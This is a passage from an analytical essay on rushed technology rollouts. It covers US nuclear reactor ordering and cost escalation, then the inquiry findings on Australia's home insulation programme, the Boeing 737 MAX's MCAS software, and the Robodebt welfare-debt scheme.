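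Documents from the time are more useful for this question than cost records, because a planned loss and a bad forecast look the same in the accounts. In its annual report issued in 1967, GE wrote that commitments "made to win customer acceptance" of nuclear technology were still affecting its earnings. This shows that GE took on the risk to open a market, but not that it expected to lose so much.

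### The bandwagon

Orders increased after manufacturers stopped offering fixed prices. In the next year and a half, utilities ordered 44 plants on ordinary terms, under which the buyer paid for any overrun. Bupp and Derian (1978), in *Light Water*, called this the "bandwagon market". Montgomery and Quirk find that utilities seem to have based their 1966 and 1967 cost estimates on the manufacturers' turnkey prices, which were promotional offers.

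The table shows Montgomery and Quirk's yearly figures. Costs are in the dollars of the time.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors entering service | Average reported cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 1966 | 21 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 1967 | 31 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 2 | $192 |
| 1969 | 8 | 0 | 2 | $205 |
| 1970 | 15 | 1 | 3 | $127 |
| 1971 | 21 | 1 | 6 | $139 |
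| 1972 | 38 | 5 | 8 | $217 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 | 7 | $240 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 | 11 | $329 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 | 10 | $428 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 | 3 | $560 |

Utilities placed more orders in 1972 to 1974 than in the whole of the 1960s, although several commercial-size plants were running by then. Misleading cost reports help explain why. Most of the first large plants to open were turnkey plants, and their owners reported only what they had paid. A utility that waited until 1971 for results would have found finished reactors costing less than $150 per kilowatt, which seemed to confirm the forecasts. Reliable feedback therefore took longer than building a plant. Utilities did not report costs for large numbers of plants built at their own risk until the mid-1970s, and orders collapsed at about the same time.

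The rush has several features of an information cascade. About 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants before Oyster Creek opened in late 1969, and they could see one another's orders but not how the plants would perform. Half of the 61 utilities that ended up with reactors bought only one, and few managed their own construction, so most had little expertise of their own. But copying isn't needed to explain the orders, since every utility saw the same low prices and had other reasons to buy:

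- Reactors reduced a utility's dependence on coal, oil and gas.
- Regulators let utilities earn a profit in proportion to the capital they invested, and reactors needed a great deal of capital.
- Utilities could pass cost increases on to their customers.
- Nuclear power seemed clean, and tighter air-quality rules were making coal plants harder to build.

Coal suppliers also influenced reactor orders. Invention & Technology reports that some utilities had asked for bids on reactors solely to bargain for cheaper coal, and that coal companies stopped cutting their prices in 1965. The orders alone don't show how much each of these motives mattered.

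The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also capped plant owners' liability for an accident, after GE and Westinghouse told Congress that they were unwilling to sell commercial reactors without such protection. Estimates of the cap's value in later decades vary widely, from about $14 billion to $233 billion in 2010 dollars, because nobody has good data on the cost of very rare accidents. Even so, the companies making the decision clearly did not carry all of the risk, which is one of the conditions under which the formal models predict haste.

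Some warnings came early enough to matter. In April 1967 the president of the National Coal Association pointed to GE's annual report as a sign that turnkey prices made nuclear power look cheaper than it was. His industry competed with nuclear power, but he was right. In June 1969 the AEC published a cost estimate of $250 per kilowatt, higher than the utilities' own estimates, and in January 1971 it raised this to $350. Utilities raised their estimates more slowly. Coal plants and coal were also getting more expensive, so a reactor could still look like a good purchase at the higher price.

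### Larger reactors and rising costs

At the end of 1967, the nine nuclear plants operating in the United States had a combined capacity of 1,004 megawatts. By the mid-1970s, a typical order was for a single reactor of about that size. Manufacturers and utilities expected larger reactors to cost less per kilowatt, as larger coal plants had. Under the two-thirds rule that Spinrad described, doubling a plant's size should cut its cost per kilowatt by 21 percent.

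Larger reactors seem to have cost more per kilowatt. In 1986 the Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistical agency, published a regression analysis of plant costs, which Gillespie and colleagues summarise. If building time stayed the same, a 25 percent larger reactor cost 12 percent less per kilowatt. But a reactor of that size also took 18 percent longer to build, which raised costs by 22 percent, for a net increase of about 7 percent. If the same relationship held over a larger range, doubling the size would raise the cost per kilowatt by about 25 percent. This estimate is rough because the agency's equation accounted for only 30 percent of the variation in building times.

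In the same analysis, cost per kilowatt rose by about 9 percent for each year later that construction started, even after allowing for size, building time and the builder's experience. Something else was making reactors more expensive, but a regression on start dates can't identify it.

The utilities' forecasts were persistently too low. The table gives the agency's inflation-adjusted costs per kilowatt for plants grouped by the year construction began.

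| Construction began | Estimate at the start | Estimate when half built | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $414 | $623 |
| 1968–69 | $361 | $552 | $1,062 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $683 | $1,407 |
| 1972–73 | $594 | $824 | $1,891 |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $1,132 | $2,346 |

The first group of plants cost about twice its initial estimate, and the last group almost four times. Even when plants in the last group were half built, their owners were still estimating less than half of the final cost. People came to call this pattern the "reverse learning curve" because engineers normally expect a new technology to get cheaper with practice. Plants finished after 1975 also took, on average, more than twice as long to build as earlier ones.

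The size of the increase depends partly on which costs a researcher counts. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected "overnight" costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Overnight costs leave out interest during construction, as if workers had built the plant in one night. These costs rose much less in many of the other countries than in the United States, and in some periods they fell, so Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

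Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that this approach hides the real cost of construction and that the early experimental reactors in the data are misleading. Both objections have some force. Leaving out interest removes much of the cost of a delay, and delay was central to the American experience. *Nuclear fusion for AI* (2026) reports that American reactor costs fell by about 14 percent a year from 1954 to 1968, but companies moved from small one-off demonstration units to the first large plants in that period, which may explain much of the decline. In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants* (2007), Koomey and Hultman calculated the full cost of electricity from individual American reactors and found that it varied widely, so a rise in the average doesn't mean that every plant was a bad investment.

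### Did the navy choose the wrong reactor?

The industry may also have had trouble because it had settled on a poor design. Cowan (1990) argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light-water reactors won because of their head start. The US Navy had developed one type to drive submarines, and it was the closest to ready when the government wanted a civilian reactor quickly, partly for Cold War prestige. Engineers gained experience with each new light-water plant, so rival designs fell further behind, even if they might have been better in the long run. If Cowan is right, political pressure caused this lock-in.

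The record of the AEC's own reactors is evidence against the idea that a better design lost. The agency tested many types, and the first reactor to generate electricity, in 1951, used liquid sodium as its coolant. Several alternatives also got as far as demonstration plants:

- The sodium-graphite plant at Hallam, Nebraska, had equipment failures, and the AEC gave up on the design in 1964.
- The plant at Piqua, Ohio, which used an organic liquid as its coolant, needed two years after completion to start a chain reaction.
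- The Fermi fast breeder reactor near Detroit began operating in 1963 and had a core meltdown in 1966.
- Two heavy-water projects had delays and operating problems.

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that light-water reactors succeeded mainly because they were the most economical and reliable in these trials.

That weakens Cowan's argument without refuting it. One or two troubled prototypes reveal little about a whole type of reactor, especially when the competing light-water design had already received naval funding. The Fermi trial was itself rushed, since the AEC signed the contract although its safety advisers wanted more research first. Canada later ran heavy-water reactors for decades. The timing of the turnkey offers also mattered. GE began selling large light-water plants in 1963, when most of the alternatives were unfinished or in trouble, and the AEC wound down its demonstration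 programmes after those sales took off.

Whichever account is right, lock-in only tied reactor buyers to one family of designs. Utilities could still buy coal plants instead, and many did, so lock-in can't explain why they stopped buying reactors altogether.

### Why the utilities retreated

Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE* reports that by 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, nearly 45 percent of all the capacity they had ordered, after spending about $10 billion on the cancelled projects. The cover of a report by OTA, the office that advised Congress on technology, shows a reactor in Washington State whose owners had suspended work indefinitely when it was 60 percent complete and had already cost $2.1 billion. The last orders came in 1978, and Gillespie and colleagues note that utilities cancelled all nine plants ordered after 1975.

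Kazlou and colleagues (2024) calculated a "failure rate" of 45 percent for 1972 to 1982, which energy researchers use to estimate how fast new technologies can spread. Aksoy, Böse and colleagues, in *Beyond Aggregate Failure Rates*, argue that a single figure does not show when the cancellations turned into a wave, what reasons the utilities gave or what economic conditions they faced. They therefore study the cancellations reactor by reactor. Montgomery and Quirk's account supports this approach, because the reasons utilities gave changed from year to year. In 1972 several utilities blamed rising costs and construction delays. In 1973 they added trouble raising money and environmental opposition, and in 1974 a slump in demand for electricity.

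The partial meltdown at **Three Mile Island** in Pennsylvania in March 1979 can't have started the retreat from nuclear power. Cancellations had already exceeded new orders by nine over 1975 and 1976, and there were eight more cancellations in 1977. The accident did hurt plants still under construction, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, demanded design changes. Plants with GE reactors cost an average of $1,363 per kilowatt if finished before the accident and $5,971 if finished after it, in 2010 dollars. That gap exaggerates the accident's effect, since the slowest and most troubled projects were bound to be among the last to finish.

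**Slower growth in demand** fits the timing much better. Electricity use had grown by 7.4 percent a year, a rate that doubles demand in about ten years. After the 1973 oil embargo, growth averaged 2.9 percent, a rate that takes 24 years to double demand. Between 1972 and 1977, the forecast of peak demand for 1990 fell by 190 GW, nearly as much as the 222 GW of nuclear capacity that utilities had ordered. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 alone and blamed worsening finances and lower demand forecasts.

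Some of the rise in building times was the utilities' choice. The trade journal Electrical World estimated that 36 percent of the reactors under construction had their schedules set back in 1974, by an average of two years, mostly because the owners had decided to slow down. A statistical link between long building times and high costs therefore doesn't prove that regulators or builders caused both.

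**Interest rates** made expensive, slow projects harder to finance. The yield on the safest corporate bonds rose from 5.5 percent in 1967 to 8.4 percent in 1976. But inflation rose too, and the real interest rate in the Energy Information Administration's study was negative in five of the years from 1971 to 1981. A shortage of cash was probably the more pressing problem. A Georgia utility, for example, deferred two reactors in 1973 after it could not get an increase in its electricity rates.

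**Tighter regulation** clearly raised costs after 1970. A 1971 court ruling on the planned Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland forced the AEC to consider every environmental effect before licensing a reactor, and by October 1972 the ruling had delayed an estimated 48 plants. The AEC calculated that safety and environmental changes required between 1971 and 1973 added about $90 per kilowatt to a plant ordered in 1973. Utilities expected such plants to cost $678 per kilowatt by 1976, so those changes directly accounted for about 13 percent of the expected cost. Delays and later rules added more. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) links the industry's unusually poor labour productivity to design changes that regulators ordered during construction.

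Opponents of nuclear power raised objections at licensing hearings, but they did not cause all of the delay. Uncontested applications filed in 1966 took an average of 8.7 months to get a construction permit, while those filed in 1970 took 28.3 months, although only three in the later group were uncontested. The AEC's staff had more applications than they could handle because so many utilities had ordered reactors at once. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors with longer operating-licence reviews had fewer reportable safety events afterwards, even after accounting for many other factors. This is a correlation, but it suggests that not all of the licensing delay was wasted.

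**Premature scale-up** explains much of the cost increase before the new rules arrived. In March 1970, Electrical World reported that labour trouble had delayed 28 plants under construction, licensing 25 and late delivery of pressure vessels 21. Several of these problems came from a sudden surge in orders for a product that few companies could make. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the rise in costs from 1976 to 1987 came from items outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. This suggests organising such complex projects was at least as hard as making the equipment.

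Montgomery and Quirk estimate that general construction inflation and higher interest rates would have raised reactor costs by perhaps 60 percent between 1972 and 1976. Costs actually rose 136 percent, so reactors were nearly 50 percent more expensive than inflation and interest alone would have made them. Scale-up and regulation must account for most of the difference. Their effects are hard to separate because utilities had started so many plants with unfinished designs that each new safety rule required changes to dozens of half-built reactors. If utilities had first built a few large plants and learned from them, complying with the same rules would have cost much less.

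Utilities most likely cut back their reactor orders when they did because demand was falling and money was scarce, and high costs most likely kept orders from recovering when demand picked up in 1977 and 1978. But cost data can't prove this, because demand, inflation, regulation and reactor size all changed within a few years of one another.

### France kept building

France also built fast, under more direct political pressure. After the oil shock, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer's government announced a large nuclear programme in March 1974, three years before the first reactor of the new series produced power. By the end of the 1990s the state-owned utility, Électricité de France, had connected 58 light-water reactors to the grid, and they supplied about three quarters of the country's electricity. France had no abrupt retreat, which suggests that haste and political direction are not enough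 to cause one.

French costs rose as well, though researchers disagree about how much. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found substantial increases even under these favourable conditions and called the pattern "negative learning by doing". *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) used construction costs that the French national audit office had since published and concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the increase. It found that moving to larger reactors raised costs, but that repeating the same model at the same size allowed builders to learn. The French record therefore supports the view that constantly increasing the size of reactors was a large part of the American problem.

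France had several other advantages. It adopted a Westinghouse design under licence, and American utilities already had 36 reactors in service by the end of 1973, so the United States had in effect tested the technology for it. A single utility ordered France's reactors in standard series, while American orders came from dozens of utilities with different engineers and builders. France also had little oil or gas and a declining coal industry, which made it harder to abandon nuclear power. Because all these differences favoured France, comparing the two countries can't show which mattered most. France's continued building doesn't prove that its programme succeeded either, since a state-owned monopoly can keep building after a private company would have run out of money.

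The American retreat may have gone too far. Lang (2017) argues in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* that the world lost substantial benefits when the rapid early fall in nuclear costs ended and reactors stopped replacing fossil fuels. The argument depends on how long costs would have kept falling, and the early fall began with small demonstration reactors, whose costs are a poor guide to those of large plants. Many of the cancelled plants were also meant to meet demand that never appeared.

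Even so, early operating results made reactors look worse than they turned out to be. Montgomery and Quirk described a 1978 dispute over whether the largest reactors were too unreliable to be worth building, when a typical large unit had been running for only two or three years. According to *Nuclear fusion for AI*, nuclear plants were available about 50 percent of the time in 1970 and are available 80 to 90 percent of the time today. Utilities that had bought too many reactors because of misleadingly low prices could also have rejected good ones by judging them on their first few years of operation.

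## What public inquiries found: home insulation, the Boeing 737 MAX and Robodebt

Three inquiries with legal power to demand documents examined a home insulation stimulus programme, the Boeing 737 MAX and Robodebt, a system for collecting welfare debts. They uncovered much more about what managers knew and who had tried to stop them than the American utilities' order books show. In each case, someone raised a central problem before wide use began, and the people in charge went ahead anyway.

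### Australia's Home Insulation Program

In February 2009 the Australian government announced a A$42 billion stimulus package to protect the economy from the global financial crisis. About A$2.7 billion of it was to pay for insulating 2.2 million homes in two and a half years, or 880,000 a year. Installers had previously fitted ceiling insulation in 65,000 to 70,000 existing homes a year, according to an industry estimate in a Senate inquiry report, so the plan required the trade to grow about thirteenfold almost at once.

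The political pressure had an economic reason, since a stimulus helps only if the money reaches people while the economy is weak. The government therefore set a start date of 1 July 2009, which left no time to try the programme in one region first. *Best Laid Plans* (Padula, 2022), a teaching case that cites the later royal commission, reports that the officials who designed the programme were told to assess the risks of different delivery models and not to consult the industry.

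Officials first planned to hire large firms to manage the work in each region. At the end of March 2009 the government replaced this plan with a rebate. Householders chose their own installer, and the government paid the bill up to a limit. The rebate was easier to launch by July, and it let small new firms start work immediately. The Conversation's *Insulation royal commission exposes fatal market flaws* describes the switch as one of two crucial flaws that the royal commissioner, Ian Hanger, identified, because it left oversight of the work to start-up companies.

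Before the launch, officials also dropped a plan to train every installer and required training only for supervisors. Crikey reports that Hanger found South Australia was the only state that licensed installers. In other states, only general workplace safety law covered the trade, so the training requirement would have been the main safeguard specific to the job.

The most important objection concerned reflective foil. An installer who fixes foil to the ceiling joists with metal staples can pierce a live cable and electrify the whole sheet. Industry representatives told the department that installers in New Zealand had died this way, but the programme still allowed foil, partly because officials took risk to mean risk to the Commonwealth, such as overspending or fraud. Hanger rejected that definition. He also criticised senior managers for failing to give ministers frank advice, according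 to *Royal Commissioner calls for reinvigorating 'frank and candid'* (2014).

Matthew Fuller died on 14 October 2009, Rueben Barnes on 18 November, Marcus Wilson on 21 November and Mitchell Sweeney on 4 February 2010. Wilson died from heat exhaustion and the other three from electric shocks. The government banned metal staples for fastening foil insulation soon after Fuller's death, but it did not stop the use of foil until after Sweeney's. It ended the whole programme on 19 February 2010, less than eight months after the full launch. Established insulation firms immediately lost their market, and the government had to pay for safety inspections in homes it had already paid to insulate.

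Hanger held the government responsible for putting very large numbers of inexperienced workers into dangerous jobs. "It should have done more to protect them," he wrote, as quoted in The Conversation's *Royal commission says insulation deaths were fault of the government's program*. *Royal Commission Says Home Insulation Program Was Poorly Planned And Poorly Implemented* (2014) lists some of the seven failings he found, including a conflict between the programme's two aims, since insulating homes well called for a slower start than stimulating the economy did.

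That conflict makes the case harder to judge than the groundnut scheme. Delaying the programme by a year would have saved lives but removed much of the economic reason for it. It would probably have been better to spend the money quickly on something that could safely expand thirteenfold, and to expand insulation work only as fast as installers could be trained.

Some critics think Hanger blamed the wrong government. Menadue, in *The Royal Commission into the Home Insulation Program*, argues that the states were responsible for workplace safety. In law this is mostly right, but the states had designed their inspections for a small trade, and the Commonwealth gave them only a few months to prepare for a huge one. Austin, in *Hanger's HIP royal commission*, objects that the inquiry did not examine how far the programme achieved its aims. This is a serious gap, because judging the decision to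 move quickly requires an estimate of the benefits of doing so.

### Did house fires become more or less common?

Newspapers reported fires in newly insulated homes throughout the programme, and defenders replied that the number of fires per installation had fallen. Climate Control News' *Insulation program represents a litany of failures* gives 224 house fires, while Wikipedia's *Royal Commission into the Home Insulation Program* gives 94 fires related to insulation. The lower number may be an earlier or stricter count.

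Installers insulated roughly 1.1 million homes before the programme ended, so 224 fires is a rate of about 1 in 4,900 homes, and 94 is about 1 in 11,700. At those rates, the 67,500 or so jobs the industry did each year before the programme would have led to between 6 and 14 fires a year. The dispute therefore depends on whether the industry back then caused more or fewer fires than that in homes it had recently insulated.

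This is hard to settle with records from before 2009, and both sides could be using honest figures. A total for all fires involving insulation includes homes insulated decades earlier, so it overstates the old rate and makes the programme look safe by comparison. But the old records probably miss some fires, because firefighters and reporters had little reason to look for a link with recent insulation until the programme became notorious.

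The same calculation applies to the deaths. At the old pace, 1.1 million installations would have taken about sixteen years, and four deaths in that time would have averaged one every four years. Few people outside the trade would have noticed, so the lack of famous deaths before 2009 is weak evidence that the old trade was safer per job. How the men died is a stronger argument against the programme, because better training and a ban on foil were available and would have addressed the specific dangers.

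### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing was under pressure from Airbus, which in December 2010 launched the A320neo, a version of its existing short-haul jet with new engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, which would have taken years longer than updating the 737. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for many years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. As part of the same purchase, Boeing offered the airline a 737 with new engines, which it formally launched as the 737 MAX the following month.

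Boeing then had more than five years before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, certified the MAX in March 2017, which was not a particularly short time to update an aircraft. The pressure caused harm mainly through Boeing's sales promise that pilots who already flew the 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. Boeing had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Any new feature that pilots had to practise using therefore threatened the MAX's main advantage for existing customers.

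The 737 MAX's engines were larger and sat further forward than those on earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the software behind the crashes, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

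Flight tests in early 2016 showed that the MAX also handled poorly at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to correct this, and programme managers approved the change in March 2016.

| | Original MCAS | After the 2016 change |
|---|---|---|
| When it could activate | High speed only | High and low speed |
| What triggered it | The angle sensor and a measure of acceleration | One angle sensor |
| Largest movement of the tail each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

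The original version of MCAS, the software that pushed the plane's nose down, needed two separate signals to agree before it activated. In the new version, one broken sensor could make it push the nose down four times as far as before, and it could activate again a few seconds after a pilot had corrected it. Boeing had rated the danger on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, but its simulator tests did not include the other false alarms that a broken sensor would set off at the same time. Around the time of the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Many of the FAA officials overseeing the aircraft did not know how powerful the software had become.

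The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The committee's staff found several early warnings. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing also rejected a cockpit light to warn that MCAS was not working. According to AirInsight's (2020) summary of the findings, Boeing either dismissed such concerns or failed to deal with them properly.

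Some of these engineers had an official duty to object, because the FAA lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf while Boeing continues to pay them. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The survey does not show that this pressure changed any decision about MCAS.

The factory was also under pressure. Ed Pierson, a senior manager there, asked Boeing in June 2018 to halt production because tired workers were making mistakes, but production continued. Whether such mistakes contributed to either crash is disputed. Ethiopian investigators suspected a manufacturing fault had disabled the sensor on the second plane that crashed, while American and French investigators thought a bird had probably hit it.

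Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, thirteen minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded airlines what to do if the stabilizer on the tail moved without a command from the pilots, but it did not ground the 737 MAX. In December, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or one every two or three years. Officials let flights continue while Boeing corrected the software. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed nineteen weeks after the first accident, killing all 157 people on board. At the rate the analysts had estimated, the chance of another crash within nineteen weeks was between 11 and 17 percent, and lower while few of the aircraft were flying.

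Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, the FAA on 13 March 2019. The FAA allowed flights again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once per event, and it required pilots to train in a simulator. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) puts Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars, far more than the simulator training would have cost. The repaired aircraft has stayed in wide use, so the failure was in how Boeing designed and introduced one system rather than in the whole aircraft.

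### How much did maintenance and pilot training matter?

Some pilots and politicians argued, with substantial evidence, that better airlines would have avoided both crashes. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air jet, and the airline's engineers fitted it without proof that they had tested it properly. The evening before the crash, a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them keep control, and they switched off the motor that moved the tail. But they left important details out of their fault report, and the airline flew the aircraft again the next morning.

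The Ethiopian pilots switched off the motor too. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand, partly because they had left the engines at take-off power. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators agreed that MCAS had started the emergency but complained that the Ethiopian report included too little about how the crew handled it.

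Safe designs have to allow for ordinary repair shops and average pilots, which weakens the argument. Sensors break regularly, and a Boeing test pilot had struggled with the problem in a simulator. Two airlines on different continents lost the same new model in the same way within five months, which is hard to explain by poor local standards alone. Boeing was also partly responsible for the inadequate training. Lion Air had considered simulator training for the MAX, but Boeing employees persuaded it that this was unnecessary.

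Better maintenance would probably have prevented the first crash, and a faster or more practised crew might have survived either one. But changing the software to compare both sensors would have protected passengers on every airline, however good its pilots were.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's account, but the documents it cites are Boeing's and the FAA's own. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the committee named production pressure as one of five main factors, alongside faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The committee accepted that this could be true and concluded that the rules were inadequate.

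### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services used from 2015 to 2019 to pursue people for welfare overpayments. The pressure came from the budget. The governing coalition had promised to reduce debt, and Scott Morrison, the new social services minister, said in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In May the government adopted a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the royal commission into the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints her overview.

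The department had long compared the income people declared with their employers' reports to the tax office. Each year it chose about 20,000 files with large discrepancies. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The new scheme covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, with as little human involvement as possible. People received an automated request to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't respond, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system could calculate a debt by income averaging.

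Averaging means dividing someone's earnings equally among the fortnights in a period, often a whole year. Australian welfare law instead based each payment on what a person had earned in that particular fortnight. The two methods give the same result for someone with a steady wage, but can give very different results for a casual worker.

Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (These rates are invented for simplicity.) A woman works for half the year, earning A$1,600 a fortnight, and claims nothing then. In the other half she has no work and correctly receives the full benefit. She earns A$20,800 over the year, an average of A$800 a fortnight.

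| Each fortnight without work | True position | Position under averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$800 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$350 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$250 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$350 |

Over 13 fortnights, the system calculates an overpayment of A$4,550. The scheme's 10 percent penalty brings the woman's bill to A$5,005, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing. To disprove the debt, she might need payslips from five years earlier, when the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Peter Whiteford, the royal commission's expert on social policy, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year begin at different times.

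The department ran small-scale tests but did not use them to decide whether to continue. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of people contacted the department, which suggested that most debts in a full rollout would be calculated by averaging, because most people would not respond. Nobody properly evaluated the pilots. The last stage of a limited online release involved about 1,000 people, and in September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as officers had once reviewed in a year.

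Because of this haste, nobody had tested the screens on members of the public, and the system sometimes deleted declared income or counted the same earnings twice. Staff also deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online, because the savings depended on avoiding phone calls. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

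### How the legal objections to Robodebt failed

Robodebt's central problem was not really a discovery of the rollout. Government lawyers had identified it before the Cabinet approved the scheme, and others raised it repeatedly over the next five years:

- In November 2014, according to LSJ, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not accord with the legislation.
- In February 2015 a briefing told Morrison that the law would need to change. A few weeks later the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and wrongly claimed that the way officials assessed income would stay the same.
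- In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to a minister about false debts. The department paused the online system in January 2017 to fix operational problems, then resumed it.
- The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked in 2017 whether averaging was legal. Officials gave him new advice that supported it and a false explanation of why the 2014 advice no longer applied. His report in April did not challenge the scheme's legality, and ministers cited it for years.
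- Members of an administrative tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department recalculated those particular debts, did not appeal, and carried on using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so few people knew about them.
- In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The department that had asked for the advice never had the draft completed and did not act on it.

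A claim in the Federal Court changed the government's position. The department faced a public ruling, so it asked the Solicitor-General, the government's second-highest law officer, for an opinion. In September 2019 he advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. That November the government announced that it would stop raising debts this way, almost three years after the press first reported the false bills and five years after the first legal advice.

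### What Robodebt cost

In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based on averaging. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of these debts from 381,000 people. A first settlement in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation. The royal commission then uncovered documents that supported a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. This claim led to a second settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

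The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts Robodebt's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of this is the A$1.76 billion in refunded and cancelled debts, which the government had no right to collect, according to the breakdown in The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The two settlements come to as much as A$660 million. The government also had to pay for the many temporary staff who took over when the online system failed, and for years of inquiries and litigation. The scheme was meant to save A$1.7 billion but clearly lost money.

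No accounting covers the harm to people. Beach noted many documented deaths connected with Robodebt demands, and the second settlement compensates close relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death. Most people who repaid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or apply for more if they can document their losses. The administrator expects to finish paying individual claims in July 2028, twelve years after the limited online release.

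### What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all three cases, the ministers and managers who set the schedule gained from meeting a date, a sales promise or a savings target, while installers, passengers and welfare recipients bore most of the harm. The formal models predict haste under these conditions. Some of the projects were withdrawn much faster than others.

| | Home insulation | 737 MAX | Robodebt |
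|---|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | Economic stimulus | Rival aircraft | Budget savings |
| Wide use began | July 2009 | May 2017 | September 2016 |
| First widely reported harm | October 2009 | October 2018 | December 2016 |
| Retreat | February 2010 | March 2019 | November 2019 |
| Time from reported harm to retreat | 4 months | 4½ months | 35 months |

Early evidence of harm does little good unless it reaches someone who has both the power and a reason to stop. Of the three cases, Robodebt produced such evidence soonest but took the longest to be withdrawn. Evidence of false debts appeared within about three months of the full rollout, but the people affected were poor and scattered, and each one had to prove a separate error. Ministers could present their complaints as attempts to avoid repaying public money, whereas a second 737 MAX crash could not be dismissed in a similar way.

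Haste also mattered more in some cases than in others. It explains the insulation deaths fairly well, because the July start date led to the rebate and probably to the weaker training rules. On the MAX, the wish to avoid simulator training did more damage than schedule pressure. Robodebt would have been unlawful even if it had been introduced slowly, because its savings depended on a method that the law did not allow. Holmes observed that legislation to permit that method would have met strong opposition, which gave officials a motive to avoid the question of its legality. A slower rollout would still have fixed the faulty screens and perhaps exposed the scheme before it reached hundreds of thousands of people.

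Objections also failed for different reasons. Insulation manufacturers had no part in the process, and the officials who heard their objections did not count the possible death of an installer as a risk to the programme. Boeing's engineers raised questions one at a time with colleagues who could each give a reassuring answer, and nobody considered those answers together after MCAS became more powerful. In the Robodebt case, officials understood the objection and kept it from the people who could act on it.

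The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) are mostly meant to close these gaps. A budget proposal should state whether it needs new legislation and include any legal advice on the point. Officials should complete a draft legal opinion within three months or record why they have not. The tribunal's successor should publish important first-level decisions. These rules make it harder for a warning to get lost before it reaches the person who decides, without relying on anyone to be wiser or braver. That seems more realistic than calling for a better culture, though a determined official could still write a misleading proposal.

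### How far to trust an inquiry

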